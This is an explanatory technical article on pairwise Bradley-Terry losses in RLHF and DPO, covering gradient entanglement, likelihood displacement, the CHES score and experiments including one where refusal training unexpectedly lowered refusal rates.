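# Gradient variance and instability in pairwise Bradley-Terry losses for RLHF, and the proposed alternatives

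## How language models are trained from pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and produces a response by drawing one token at a time. After training on large amounts of text, the model can continue a passage but can't reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on example answers and then on judgements of which answers are better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three basic steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, fit a second model to human preferences, and optimise the first model against the second model's scores. Developers now use other methods alongside RLHF in the later stages of training.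 For mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer, they often reward correctness directly. Human judgements still matter for qualities such as clarity or tone, because nobody has a program that can check them.

### Why people compare and do not grade

Judges asked for a mark out of ten use the scale differently, so one may give a seven where another gives a five. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) instead trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. It used choices mainly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. The paper also compared the two formats using labels computed from the true reward. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores, probably because the scale of the rewards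 varied so much. On Atari, neither format was consistently better.

Later measurements on human judges mostly support this, though the advantage of comparison can be small. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same professional translators judge the same translations singly and side by side. For English to German, agreement (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.23 to 0.36 when translators marked errors in two translations at once. When they only picked the better translation, which is the format closest to RLHF, agreement was just 0.24, but the work was about a third cheaper. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a clearer gap among experts on Chinese painting, whose rankings agreed at 0.80 when they compared paintings and 0.70 when they rated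 them.

AI models now do much of the judging, and the advantage of comparisons over separate scores depends on what they are judging. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two AI judges' verdicts on one measure correlated at 0.71 when they compared responses directly and at 0.36 when they scored each response separately. Reaching the same reliability would take about seven judge calls per response with separate scores and 1.6 with comparisons. The judges' separate scores agreed more on overall quality, correlating at 0.59 among responses from a single model.

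Comparisons also distort preferences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) points out that they amplify small and often unimportant differences of tone or style, and that they can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Ratings and comparisons can even give opposite preferences. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that preferences inferred from ratings disagreed with direct rankings 60% of the time, for human and AI judges alike. The most important problem for training is that a comparison shows which response a judge prefers but not by how much, so, as Zhao and colleagues observe, the resulting scores have arbitrary units. Some projects ask judges how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that they still reduce the answer to a binary label before training the reward model.

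### From comparisons to rewards

To turn choices into numbers, developers use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response y to a prompt x a hidden score, here called its reward r(x, y), and makes the probability of winning a comparison depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(y_1 beats y_2) = exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2)) = σ(r_1 − r_2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

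The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the better response's probability to 0.73, and a gap of 2 raises it to 0.88. Only the gap affects the prediction, as with chess ratings, so rewards of 5 and 4 give the same probability as rewards of 105 and 104.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. Write y_w for the response the judge chose and y_l for the one the judge rejected, with rewards r_w and r_l. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all comparisons of

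−log σ(r_w − r_l).

If the chosen response leads by 1, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31.

The Bradley-Terry model is convenient but fits human judges imperfectly. It assumes that the chance of choosing the lower-reward option shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward grows, but tired or careless people make some mistakes however large the gap is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. They also shifted and rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, since the comparisons don't determine the rewards' absolute level.

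### From rewards to a better policy

The language model under training is the policy, written π_θ, where θ stands for its parameters, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability it gives to the whole response y after the prompt x. The aim is high reward, with a restraint:

maximise the average of r(x, y) over responses drawn from π_θ, minus β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because without the penalty the policy can collapse to a few high-scoring answers. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) starts from the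 same objective and reward-model loss, so both are still in use.

Ordinary differentiation cannot pass through the drawing of discrete tokens. The policy gradient gets around this with an identity from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Let R(x, y) be the reward after subtracting the KL penalty for that response. The gradient of the objective is then the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of

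R(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x).

In practice, one samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to raise each response's log-probability in proportion to its score. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in much early RLHF, also limits how far a token's probability can move and still improve the objective before the policy generates new responses.

### Bias and variance

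These gradients are averages over more prompts and responses than anyone can process, so each training step estimates the gradient from a small random batch. This estimate, called a stochastic gradient, is *unbiased* if its average over all possible batches equals the true gradient. Its *variance* measures how widely individual estimates scatter around that average. A larger batch reduces the variance (ten times as many independent samples cut it to a tenth) but does not reduce a bias built into each sample's contribution.

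*ABC* (2026), a paper on reducing this noise, uses a two-response example to show how large it can be. Suppose the policy has one parameter and picks a good response, worth 1, with probability p, and a bad one, worth 0, otherwise. The true gradient is p(1 − p), and an estimate from a single draw has variance p(1 − p)³. At p = 0.1, the estimate is 0 in nine draws out of ten, on average, and 0.9 in the other. Its mean is 0.09, which matches the true gradient, but its standard deviation is 0.27, three times as large. Averaging 900 draws reduces the standard deviation to a tenth of the true gradient.

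Subtracting a reference value, called the baseline, from every reward can reduce variance without introducing bias. The expected gradient stays the same provided the baseline does not depend on the particular response drawn (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*). In the example above, with p = 0.5, subtracting the expected reward makes every draw give the exact gradient, 0.25. But it can also increase the variance, which rises from 0.0009 to 0.058 when p = 0.9.

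Other remedies reduce variance but introduce bias. One example, as Han and Hu note, is clipping the ratio between the policy's current probability for a token and its probability when the response was sampled. The tradeoff can be worthwhile, but *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that a biased gradient can make the policy converge to a suboptimal solution, and more data of the same kind will not correct this.

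### Applying the pairwise loss to the policy itself

Training a separate reward model and then sampling from the policy throughout a second round of training is laborious. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which avoids both steps by deriving a pairwise loss on the policy from the same KL-penalised objective.

1. Write out the KL term. The task is to maximise the average, over the policy's responses, of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

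2. Find the best possible policy. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log π(y|x) − log(π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)). The product in the last bracket is not yet a probability, because over all responses it adds up to some total Z(x) and not to 1. Divide it by Z(x), and the quantity to minimise becomes a KL divergence from the policy to the rescaled product, minus log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide, so the optimum is

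 π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

3. Solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

4. Subtract the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) is the same in both and cancels.

5. Put this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, replace π_opt with the policy under training, and take the negative logarithm:

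 −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The cancellation in step 4 makes the method practical, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write, and estimating it takes a lot of computation. The remaining terms depend only on the probabilities that two models give to two known texts. The quantity β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) serves as the reward, and later work calls it the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that dropping the prompt-dependent term loses nothing at the optimum, because two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy.

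That result describes the end point of training when comparisons follow Bradley-Terry. It does not determine how the log-probabilities change along the way. For example, if β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, the gap is 1, and the loss is 0.31. If training had instead lowered the chosen response's log-probability by 5 and the rejected one's by 15, the gap and the loss would be the same.

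### Three troubles under one name

In the older pipeline, the pairwise loss trains a reward model, whose scores then serve as the reward for policy-gradient training. In DPO, the loss trains the policy directly. People complain of "instability" in both cases, but they may mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that training moves in the wrong direction. This is a minor problem for a reward model, since the level of its scores is arbitrary and the scores of both responses can fall without changing any prediction. It matters more for a language model, because its probabilities add up to 1. If the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, some other response that no judge has approved becomes more likely. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describes this as a core issue with DPO, where both probabilities fall and the rejected one falls further.

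Instability can also mean noise in the size and direction of individual training steps. Any pairwise loss has some of this noise because each batch contains only a few of the available comparisons. Policy-gradient training adds more because it samples responses from the model being trained. Rafailov and colleagues argued that without a suitable normalising term, the policy gradient's variance could be high enough to make learning unstable.

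In the simplest sense, instability means that a training run collapses and the model starts to produce poor or meaningless text. Rafailov and colleagues saw a language model degenerate when they removed the factor in DPO's gradient that gives less weight to pairs the model already orders correctly. For policy-gradient training, Lambert describes PPO's clipping as a guard against "destructively large policy updates." When gradient noise contributes to a collapse, a larger batch or a smaller step may help. But even the exact gradient of the pairwise loss can lower the probability of the response that the judge preferred, and neither change corrects that.

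## What a single comparison tells the model to change

The exact gradient can lower the preferred response's probability because the same parameters determine the probabilities of both responses. A step that makes the rejected response less likely often makes the preferred one less likely too. A short calculation for one comparison and one training step shows when this happens.

### The gradient for one pair

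Let z_w be log π_θ(y_w|x), the log-probability of the chosen response, and let z_l be that of the rejected one. Their gradients, s_w and s_l, each have one number per parameter and point in the direction that raises the corresponding log-probability fastest. The margin m is z_w − z_l minus the same difference under the reference policy. The DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(βm).

To differentiate it, work from the outside in. The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), and the derivative of βm with respect to m is β. The gradient of m is s_w − s_l, since the reference policy is frozen and contributes nothing. The product of the three is

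gradient of the loss = −β σ(−βm) · (s_w − s_l).

The factor in front of the bracket is a single number that sets only the length of the step. At the start of training the policy and the reference policy are identical, so m = 0 and the factor has size β/2, or 0.05 when β = 0.1. With the same β, the size drops to 0.027 if m grows to 10, and rises to 0.073 if m is −10, where the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. DPO therefore takes larger steps on pairs it ranks wrongly, but the direction is s_w − s_l regardless of m. A reward model's gradient has the same form, with the gradients of the two rewards in place of s_w and s_l.

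*Direct Preference Optimization* labels the two terms in the bracket "increase likelihood of y_w" and "decrease likelihood of y_l". Each label is correct for its term alone, but the optimiser adds the terms and takes a single step, so the effect on the likelihood of either response depends on both gradients.

### Three outcomes and one growing margin

Gradient descent moves the parameters by C(s_w − s_l), where C is the step size times βσ(−βm) and is always positive. For a small step, each log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that movement (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up). This gives

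change in z_w ≈ C(‖s_w‖² − s_w·s_l)

change in z_l ≈ C(s_w·s_l − ‖s_l‖²).

Here ‖s_w‖² is the squared length of s_w. The term s_w·s_l is positive when the two gradients point broadly the same way. It appears in both lines, so the change in each response depends on the other response's gradient. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) named this dependence gradient entanglement in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. Three outcomes are possible.

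- The chosen response rises and the rejected one falls if s_w·s_l is smaller than both squared lengths.
- Both fall, the rejected one further, if s_w·s_l lies above ‖s_w‖² and below ‖s_l‖².
- Both rise, the chosen one further, if s_w·s_l lies above ‖s_l‖² and below ‖s_w‖².

Subtracting the second change from the first gives the change in the margin, C‖s_w − s_l‖². A squared length is never negative, so the margin grows and the loss improves in all three cases. The comparison fixes the direction of the difference but leaves the direction of each response ambiguous, because that depends on the geometry of the two gradients. It rules out only the case where the chosen response falls and the rejected one rises.

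How much this matters depends on what the data are for. Yuan and colleagues point to safety training, where making the rejected response more likely defeats the purpose. They also point to training on a stronger model's answers or on human solutions, where the chosen response should stay likely. When both responses came from a model still in training, as in early RLHF, it is less clear that the chosen one should become more likely.

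The drop can also become large if the steps keep pointing in the same direction. In a toy problem in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), DPO drove the probabilities of both responses towards zero. Later work calls the fall in the probability of chosen responses "likelihood displacement".

### Changing the balance between the two responses

Suppose a model has two parameters, with s_w = (1, 0) and s_l = (1.5, 1). Then ‖s_w‖² = 1, ‖s_l‖² = 3.25 and s_w·s_l = 1.5, which is the second case above. DPO weights the two gradients equally, so (leaving out the step size) the parameters move by (1, 0) − (1.5, 1) = (−0.5, −1). The chosen log-probability falls by 0.5 and the rejected one by 1.75.

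A different loss might give the chosen gradient more weight. The table shows the result for several ratios.

| Weight on s_w : weight on s_l | Movement | Change in z_w | Change in z_l | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | (−0.5, −1) | −0.5 | −1.75 | +1.25 |
| 2 : 1 | (0.5, −1) | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| 3 : 1 | (1.5, −1) | +1.5 | +1.25 | +0.25 |
| 4 : 1 | (2.5, −1) | +2.5 | +2.75 | −0.25 |

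The first three rows show all the outcomes for the same pair of responses, and the margin grows in each. It does not grow fastest in the row where both responses change in the desired direction. The last row shows that the margin is guaranteed to grow only when the weights are equal. In this example, it starts to shrink once the ratio passes 3.5.

The same reasoning covers any loss that depends on the policy only through z_w and z_l. By the chain rule, its downhill direction is always

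d_w s_w − d_l s_l,

where d_w is how fast the loss falls as z_w rises, and d_l is how fast it rises as z_l rises. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, call these two numbers incentive coefficients. The model and the data determine s_w and s_l, so the choice of loss enters a single step only through d_w and d_l. The changes become

change in z_w ∝ d_w‖s_w‖² − d_l(s_w·s_l)

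change in z_l ∝ d_w(s_w·s_l) − d_l‖s_l‖².

Take the usual case where both coefficients and the dot product are positive. The chosen response does not fall if the first line is at least zero, and the rejected one does not rise if the second is at most zero. Solving both for the ratio gives

s_w·s_l / ‖s_w‖² ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ ‖s_l‖² / s_w·s_l.

Yuan and colleagues derived the two inequalities separately, and Chen and colleagues combined them into one interval, which they call the disentanglement band. Both responses become less likely if the ratio is below the band, and more likely if it is above. In the example, the band runs from 1.5/1 = 1.5 to 3.25/1.5 ≈ 2.17, so the ratio of 2 is inside it and the ratios of 1 and 3 are outside.

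The width of the band depends on how closely the gradients align. Let ρ be their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The upper edge of the band is 1/ρ² times the lower edge. This factor is 4 at ρ = 0.5, 1.44 in the example, where ρ is 0.83, and only 1.02 at ρ = 0.99. The band narrows because, when s_l is almost a multiple of s_w, nearly every movement that lowers one log-probability also lowers the other. At ρ = 1 the band contains a single ratio, at which the two parts of the gradient cancel and the model doesn't move. If the dot product is zero or negative, any positive weights work.

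The middle of the band on a logarithmic scale is ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖, the ratio at which the two gradients contribute equally to the step. Chen and colleagues steer training towards this point with a correction called reward calibration. Finding the band normally requires computing the two gradients separately over all trainable parameters, but on Mistral 7B they got a similar band using only the output layer's gradients.

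### What different losses do to the ratio

DPO's ratio is always 1, so whether it lies inside the band depends only on the model and the data. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer than the chosen one. A longer rejected gradient moves the whole band up, so a ratio of 1 is more likely to lie below it, where the probabilities of both responses fall.

Other losses change the ratio, sometimes as a side effect. IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces DPO's logarithm with a squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, t. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference policy, uses the average log-probability per token as the reward and requires the chosen response to lead by at least γ. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO, 2024), developed for machine translation, also drops the reference policy and adds an ordinary likelihood term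 that directly raises the chosen response's probability. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses no pairs and compares each response with a shared reference point, z_0.

| Loss | d_w | d_l | d_w/d_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | βσ(−βm) | βσ(−βm) | 1 |
| IPO | 2(t − m) | 2(t − m) | 1 |
| SimPO | (β/L_w) σ(γ − n) | (β/L_l) σ(γ − n) | L_l/L_w |
| CPO | βσ(−βq) + λ | βσ(−βq) | above 1 |
| KTO | βλ_D σ′(β(a_w − z_0)) | βλ_U σ′(β(a_l − z_0)) | varies |

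In the table, m is the margin relative to the reference policy, as before, and q is the plain margin z_w − z_l. L_w and L_l are the two responses' lengths in tokens, and n is SimPO's margin, βz_w/L_w − βz_l/L_l. For KTO, a_w and a_l are the two responses' implicit rewards divided by β, λ_D and λ_U are weights for desirable and undesirable responses, and σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). (Chen and colleagues give a simplified KTO entry without β and z_0.)

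Once the margin passes its target, IPO's coefficients turn negative and the step shrinks the margin. Their ratio stays at 1 in IPO's original definition, but the widely used TRL library averages the log-probabilities over tokens, which changes the ratio to L_l/L_w.

SimPO gives the chosen response's gradient twice the weight of the rejected one's when the rejected response is twice as long, and half the weight when it is half as long. This can help when one gradient is much larger only because its response is longer. But SimPO corrects only for length, so it weights the gradients of two equally long responses equally, as DPO does.

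CPO raises the ratio, possibly by a lot. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* set β to 0.1 and gave the likelihood term a weight of 1. With those values d_l can't exceed 0.1, so the ratio in the formula is always above 11, and it is 21 when the two responses are equally likely. Few pairs have a band that high. The loss can keep falling even if the margin shrinks, because any increase in the chosen response's likelihood lowers the likelihood term.

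KTO's ratio can be above or below one. The function σ′ peaks at zero and falls off on both sides, so a response far from the reference point gets little weight, whether the model already handles it well or gets it badly wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because a response labeled desirable but given a very low reward may be mislabeled. But a chosen response that has already fallen far gets only a weak push back up.

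### Why the two gradients point the same way

At a single word, the gradients of a good answer and a bad one often point in opposite directions. A language model computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so one token can gain probability only if others lose it. Suppose the chosen response is one token with probability p_w and the rejected response is another with probability p_l. If the scores are the parameters, a DPO step changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to 1 − p_w + p_l and the rejected one in proportion to −(1 + p_w − p_l). The step therefore never lowers the chosen token's probability or raises the rejected token's.

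Yuan and colleagues proved a version of this for a model where training changes only the last layer. If the model assigns equal probability to each of M tokens, and h is the internal vector that feeds the last layer, then s_w·s_l = −‖h‖²/M and ‖s_w‖² = ‖s_l‖² = (M − 1)‖h‖²/M. The dot product is negative, so DPO raises the chosen token's probability and lowers the rejected token's.

Longer responses usually share tokens, so one update can raise or lower the probability of both. Suppose two responses are identical except for their last token. In the same last-layer model, the step that separates the final tokens also changes the log-probability of the shared text before them by some amount A, because every position uses the same layer. The chosen response's log-probability then changes by A + ‖h‖² and the rejected one's by A − ‖h‖² (again leaving out the step size). If |A| is larger than ‖h‖²,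 both log-probabilities rise when A is positive and fall when A is negative. Yuan and colleagues argue that a long shared beginning makes this more likely.

If the differing token is in the middle, the text after it matters too. For this case Yuan and colleagues use a simpler model that treats the scores at each position as the parameters, and the changes in the chosen response then differ by position:

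1. Before the differing token nothing changes, since both responses have the same tokens in the same context and their gradients cancel.
2. At the differing token the chosen log-probability rises, in proportion to 1 − p_w + p_l.
3. After it, the chosen log-probability falls at each position.

The third result assumes that, after the chosen word, each shared token is at least as probable as it is after the rejected word, and every alternative to it is no more probable. The gradient for a token is largest when the model is unsure of it, so the rejected response has the stronger gradient on the shared tokens. DPO subtracts that gradient, and the net update makes these tokens less likely. If the shared tokens were more probable after the rejected word, and their alternatives less probable, the update would make the shared tokens more likely.

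Suppose a shared token has probability u after the chosen word and v after the rejected one, and only one other token is possible at that position. The change at that position is then proportional to 2(1 − u)(v − u), which is −0.02 when u = 0.9 and v = 0.8. If the two differing words started out equally likely, the gain at the chosen word is 1 on the same scale, so it would take 50 such shared tokens to cancel it. With v = 0.4, it would take ten. One differing word followed by a sentence of identical text can therefore be enough to make the whole chosen response less likely.

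Yuan and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 small, an early language model, which they first fine-tuned and then trained with DPO to label the sentiment of short messages. The chosen response gave the correct sentiment and the rejected one the opposite. They wrote the responses in four formats:

- a single token, "Positive" or "Negative"
- a short ending, as in "Positive sentiment"
- a long ending, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement"
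- text on both sides, as in "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement"

Among the first three formats, the chosen log-probability rose only for the single token. It fell with the short ending and fell further with the long one. The cosine similarity of the two gradients soon turned negative for the single token, but was positive for the short ending and higher for the long one. In the fourth format, the token-by-token gradient similarity was below zero between "positive" and "negative", but much higher for the identical tokens and in some cases close to 1.

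This is good evidence that shared text aligns the gradients, since the formats differ in little else. It is weaker evidence for the exact threshold, because the researchers report that the probability of the chosen response fell with the short and long endings, even though both met the condition for it to rise. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose.

### What happened in larger models

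The same paper reports runs on the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two open models from 2023 and 2024. The data were TL;DR, a collection of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers did not first fine-tune the models on example summaries. They trained small added matrices, leaving the original weights unchanged, for one pass through the data in batches of 16, and tracked log-probabilities on held-out comparisons.

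With DPO, both log-probabilities tended to fall, and the rejected one fell further. The same happened with R-DPO, which adds a correction for length but keeps equal weights. CPO and three other losses with an explicit term for the chosen response (DPOP, RRHF and SLiC-HF) consistently raised the chosen log-probability, as their larger d_w would suggest. SPPO, which gives each response its own target, raised the chosen log-probability and lowered the rejected one. With SimPO and the token-averaged IPO, the average log-probability per token fell for both responses. Under every loss, the two curves moved up and down together from step to step, whatever their overall trend. In another of the paper's runs on the same dataset, TL;DR, both log-probabilities trended upwards, especially near the end.

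These runs show the direction of the curves but not where the ratio lay relative to the band. Chen and colleagues tracked both while training four models of 410 million to 7 billion parameters. They used UltraFeedback Binarized, a dataset of comparisons derived from GPT-4's scores. On the smallest model, Pythia-410M, the ratio repeatedly fell below the band under DPO and IPO, and both responses lost probability. Under CPO, the ratio often reached or passed the upper edge, and both responses gained probability. Under SimPO, it stayed closer to the band, with mixed results. On Pythia-2.8B, the ratio drifted further, and it fell below the band under SimPO as well as DPO and IPO.

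CPO's gradients were less aligned than those of other methods, which gave it a wide band, but its ratio was still too high to fall inside. Losses with separate terms for the two responses generally did better. DIL-BCE kept the ratio well inside the band, but DDRO, which also has separate terms, fell outside it on Pythia-2.8B.

### How far a first-order result reaches

All these formulas describe an infinitely small step from one set of parameters. After the step, s_w, s_l and usually the coefficients have changed, and the band has moved. Chen and colleagues call their conditions "local-in-time" and use them to explain the sign of a change, not to predict a whole training curve. A run can start outside the band and enter it later. With reward calibration, CPO on Mistral 7B kept its ratio mostly inside the band, but both log-probabilities still fell together for short stretches.

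Step size is one likely cause of such discrepancies. In the first-order formulas, it multiplies both changes equally and can't alter the sign of either, but in practice it can. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that when KTO's learning rate is too high, the implicit rewards of desirable and undesirable responses both decline, when ideally only those of undesirable responses would.

The analysis also considers each pair in isolation, but a real step combines the gradients of a whole batch. Other pairs can therefore lower a chosen response's probability even if its own ratio is inside its band. Most developers also use an optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales the step separately for each parameter and carries over some of the previous movement. The rescaling alone would not undo DPO's guarantee that a single pair's margin grows, but it changes the dot products and lengths that determine whether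 the two responses' probabilities rise or fall.

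## Checking whether preferred responses lose probability

The formulas for one pair and one small step cannot predict how a whole run will end, so anyone who trains with DPO has to measure the probabilities during training. The loss and the margin can improve while the chosen response's probability falls, so one has to log the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately, on the same held-out pairs throughout training. The direction can change partway through. For example, in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked a small Qwen model and found that the chosen log-probability rose slowly and then fell, while the rejected one fell throughout.

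These curves do not show which responses gained the lost probability. Researchers can find out by sampling responses to the same prompts, with the same settings, before and after training and having one judge compare them.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses between the start and end of training, even though the loss has improved. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In mathematics, where few responses are correct, almost any displacement is catastrophic.

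### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues looked for the simplest case in which this happens by training models on a single comparison between two one-token answers. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They briefly fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO for 100 steps on one prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of answers and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

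| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | a variant of "no"; "Yes" and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
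| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The variants are separate tokens, but they differ only in capitalization or a leading space. The largest drop in probability, on Llama-3-8B, was harmless because the model still answered yes. The harmful cases came from pairs with similar meanings, such as "No" and "Never".

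Some of the harm was temporary. The table gives the largest fall between any two steps, and the wrong answers often gained early. With "No" preferred to "Never" on OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average by step 5, in all eight runs that the researchers kept. By step 25 it was no longer among the three largest gainers in any run, and "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. On Llama-3-8B, "Sure" ended 0.86 above its starting probability on average, so its fall was temporary. The experiment is good evidence that training can push a model towards the opposite answer, but weaker evidence that the model will keep favouring that answer.

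### Why the opposite answer can gain

Since a single chosen token cannot lose probability when training changes only the last layer, Razin and colleagues trace the fall to changes in h, the vector that feeds that layer, which they call the hidden embedding. The last layer stores a vector W_z for each token z, called its unembedding, and the token's raw score is W_z·h. A DPO step on one-token responses moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, so this movement changes the score of any token z in proportion to

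W_z · (W_w − W_l).

Suppose the unembeddings are (1, 0) for "No", (2, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves h by (−1, 1), which changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +2. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. In this example "Never" is a stronger form of "No", so moving h away from "Never" moves it away from negation altogether. The update to the last layer raises the score of "No" and lowers that of "Never", so the net change for "No" depends on which effect is larger.

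The same thing can happen with real unembeddings, which have thousands of dimensions. For "No" and "Never" on Gemma-2B, the component of W_w − W_l along the unembedding of "No" had length 0.16, while the orthogonal component had length 3.14. Almost all of the movement was therefore in directions unrelated to "No".

### Finding the pairs responsible

A longer response has a hidden embedding at each position, from which the model predicts the next token. Let H_w be the sum of these embeddings over the chosen response and H_l the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of a pair as

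CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The formula resembles the previous section's condition for such a fall, s_w·s_l > ‖s_w‖², but uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients, so computing the score takes only one pass through the data.

The CHES score approximates the exact expression, which multiplies each product of two embeddings by a coefficient between −2 and 2. CHES sets every coefficient to 1. On average, over 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets tested. The score also leaves out the effect of the unembeddings, so ranking pairs by score is safer than treating zero as a threshold.

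The score ranked data very well by how much probability the chosen responses would lose. The researchers took five groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a model on each group separately. On all the models tested, chosen responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. Neither the number of edits separating the two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the falls. So although shared text can cause these falls, as found earlier, counting shared words is a poor way to find the problem pairs in ordinary data.

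CHES tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, because nearly all inner products of hidden embeddings are positive in current models. To avoid filtering by length, Razin and colleagues also use a length-normalised version, which divides H_w·H_l by the product of the two responses' lengths and ‖H_w‖² by the square of the chosen response's length.

### Training a model to refuse, with the opposite result

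The same researchers then tested whether displacement could cause harm in more realistic training. They took unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse such requests, and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose the preferred response.

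Whenever a pair contained one refusal and one non-refusal, the refusal was labelled as preferred, yet DPO made both models refuse less. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The models had mostly refused before training, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. In those pairs, training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". The learning rate was the largest that still lowered the loss over the run, so a smaller one might have reduced refusals less.

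They compared three remedies. The first added a supervised term to the loss, as CPO does, with the weight that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. The second kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, about 18 pairs. The third replaced the data with responses from various other models, always pairing a refusal with a non-refusal that people had labelled.

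| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the supervised term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

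Filtering raised refusals more than the supervised term did, even though the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability, presumably to other refusals. The supervised term reversed the fall in the chosen log-probability, so choosing between these runs by that metric alone would have selected the one whose behaviour improved less.

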